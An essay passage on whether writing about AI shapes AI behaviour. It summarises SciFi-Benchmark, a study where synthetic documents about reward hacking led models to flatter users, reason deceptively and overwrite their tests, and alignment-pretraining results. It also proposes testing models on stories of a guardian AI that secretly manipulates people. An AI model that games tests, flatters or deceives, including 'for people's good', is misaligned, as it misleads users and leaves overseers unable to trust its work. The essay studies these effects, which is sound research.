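Language models learn from huge amounts of text, presumably including a good deal of science fiction and many arguments about it, and they can recall the plots. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model's memory of 824 works, including films, television series and novels, to find moments when a robot or an AI made an important decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. People then voted on which answers were good for a smaller set of the questions.

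The machines' decisions in the stories matched the voters' values only 21.2 per cent of the time. The language models' decisions matched 79.4 per cent of the time with no special instructions, and 95.8 per cent when the researchers gave them a written list of principles derived from the stories. With a prompt designed to make the models misbehave, the list raised the figure from 23.3 to 92.3 per cent.

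The gap between 21.2 and 79.4 is roughly what Bostrom's good-story bias would predict, because a robot making a sensible choice is less likely to be a key moment in a film. The 95.8 per cent figure doesn't measure how safe the models are, because the questions ask which choice is right, and a model can know that and still do something else. A machine also wrote the questions from memory, which may be wrong, and they favour dramatic decisions, so they would probably leave out something as subtle as a slight push to a wavering council member.

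Other researchers have altered training text to see whether this changes how a model acts. Hu and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wrote synthetic documents about the company's model Claude for *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. One set of documents claimed that Claude often engages in reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a trick, such as changing the test instead of fixing the program. Another set claimed that Claude never does this, and neither set contained an example of it. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users and to reason deceptively, and occasionally they overwrote the code meant to test their work. Further training of the kind Anthropic gives its commercial models removed the most severe of these behaviors.

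Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried something similar from the beginning of a model's training. They built models with 6.9 billion adjustable values, which is small by current standards, and varied the amount of training text about AI behaving well or badly. More text about badly behaved AI made the models choose bad actions more often in test scenarios. Extra text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad choices from 45 per cent to 9. Later training to make the models helpful weakened these differences but didn't eliminate them.

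Writing about AI can therefore affect what an AI does, at least in small models and when researchers add a lot of it to the training data. The documents in these experiments were synthetic and mostly unlike novels. A model trained on *I, Robot* is also trained on reviews, lecture notes and jokes about it, and nobody knows their combined effect. The tests measured plainly bad conduct, such as cheating and deception, and none of the experiments used stories about a machine that means well and misleads people for their own good.

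Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could train one copy of a model on stories in which a guardian secretly arranges things for people's good, and another on stories in which the guardian explains what it thinks and lets people decide. They could then ask each copy to help someone who is about to choose the university in the distant city, and check whether either fails to mention the open day.
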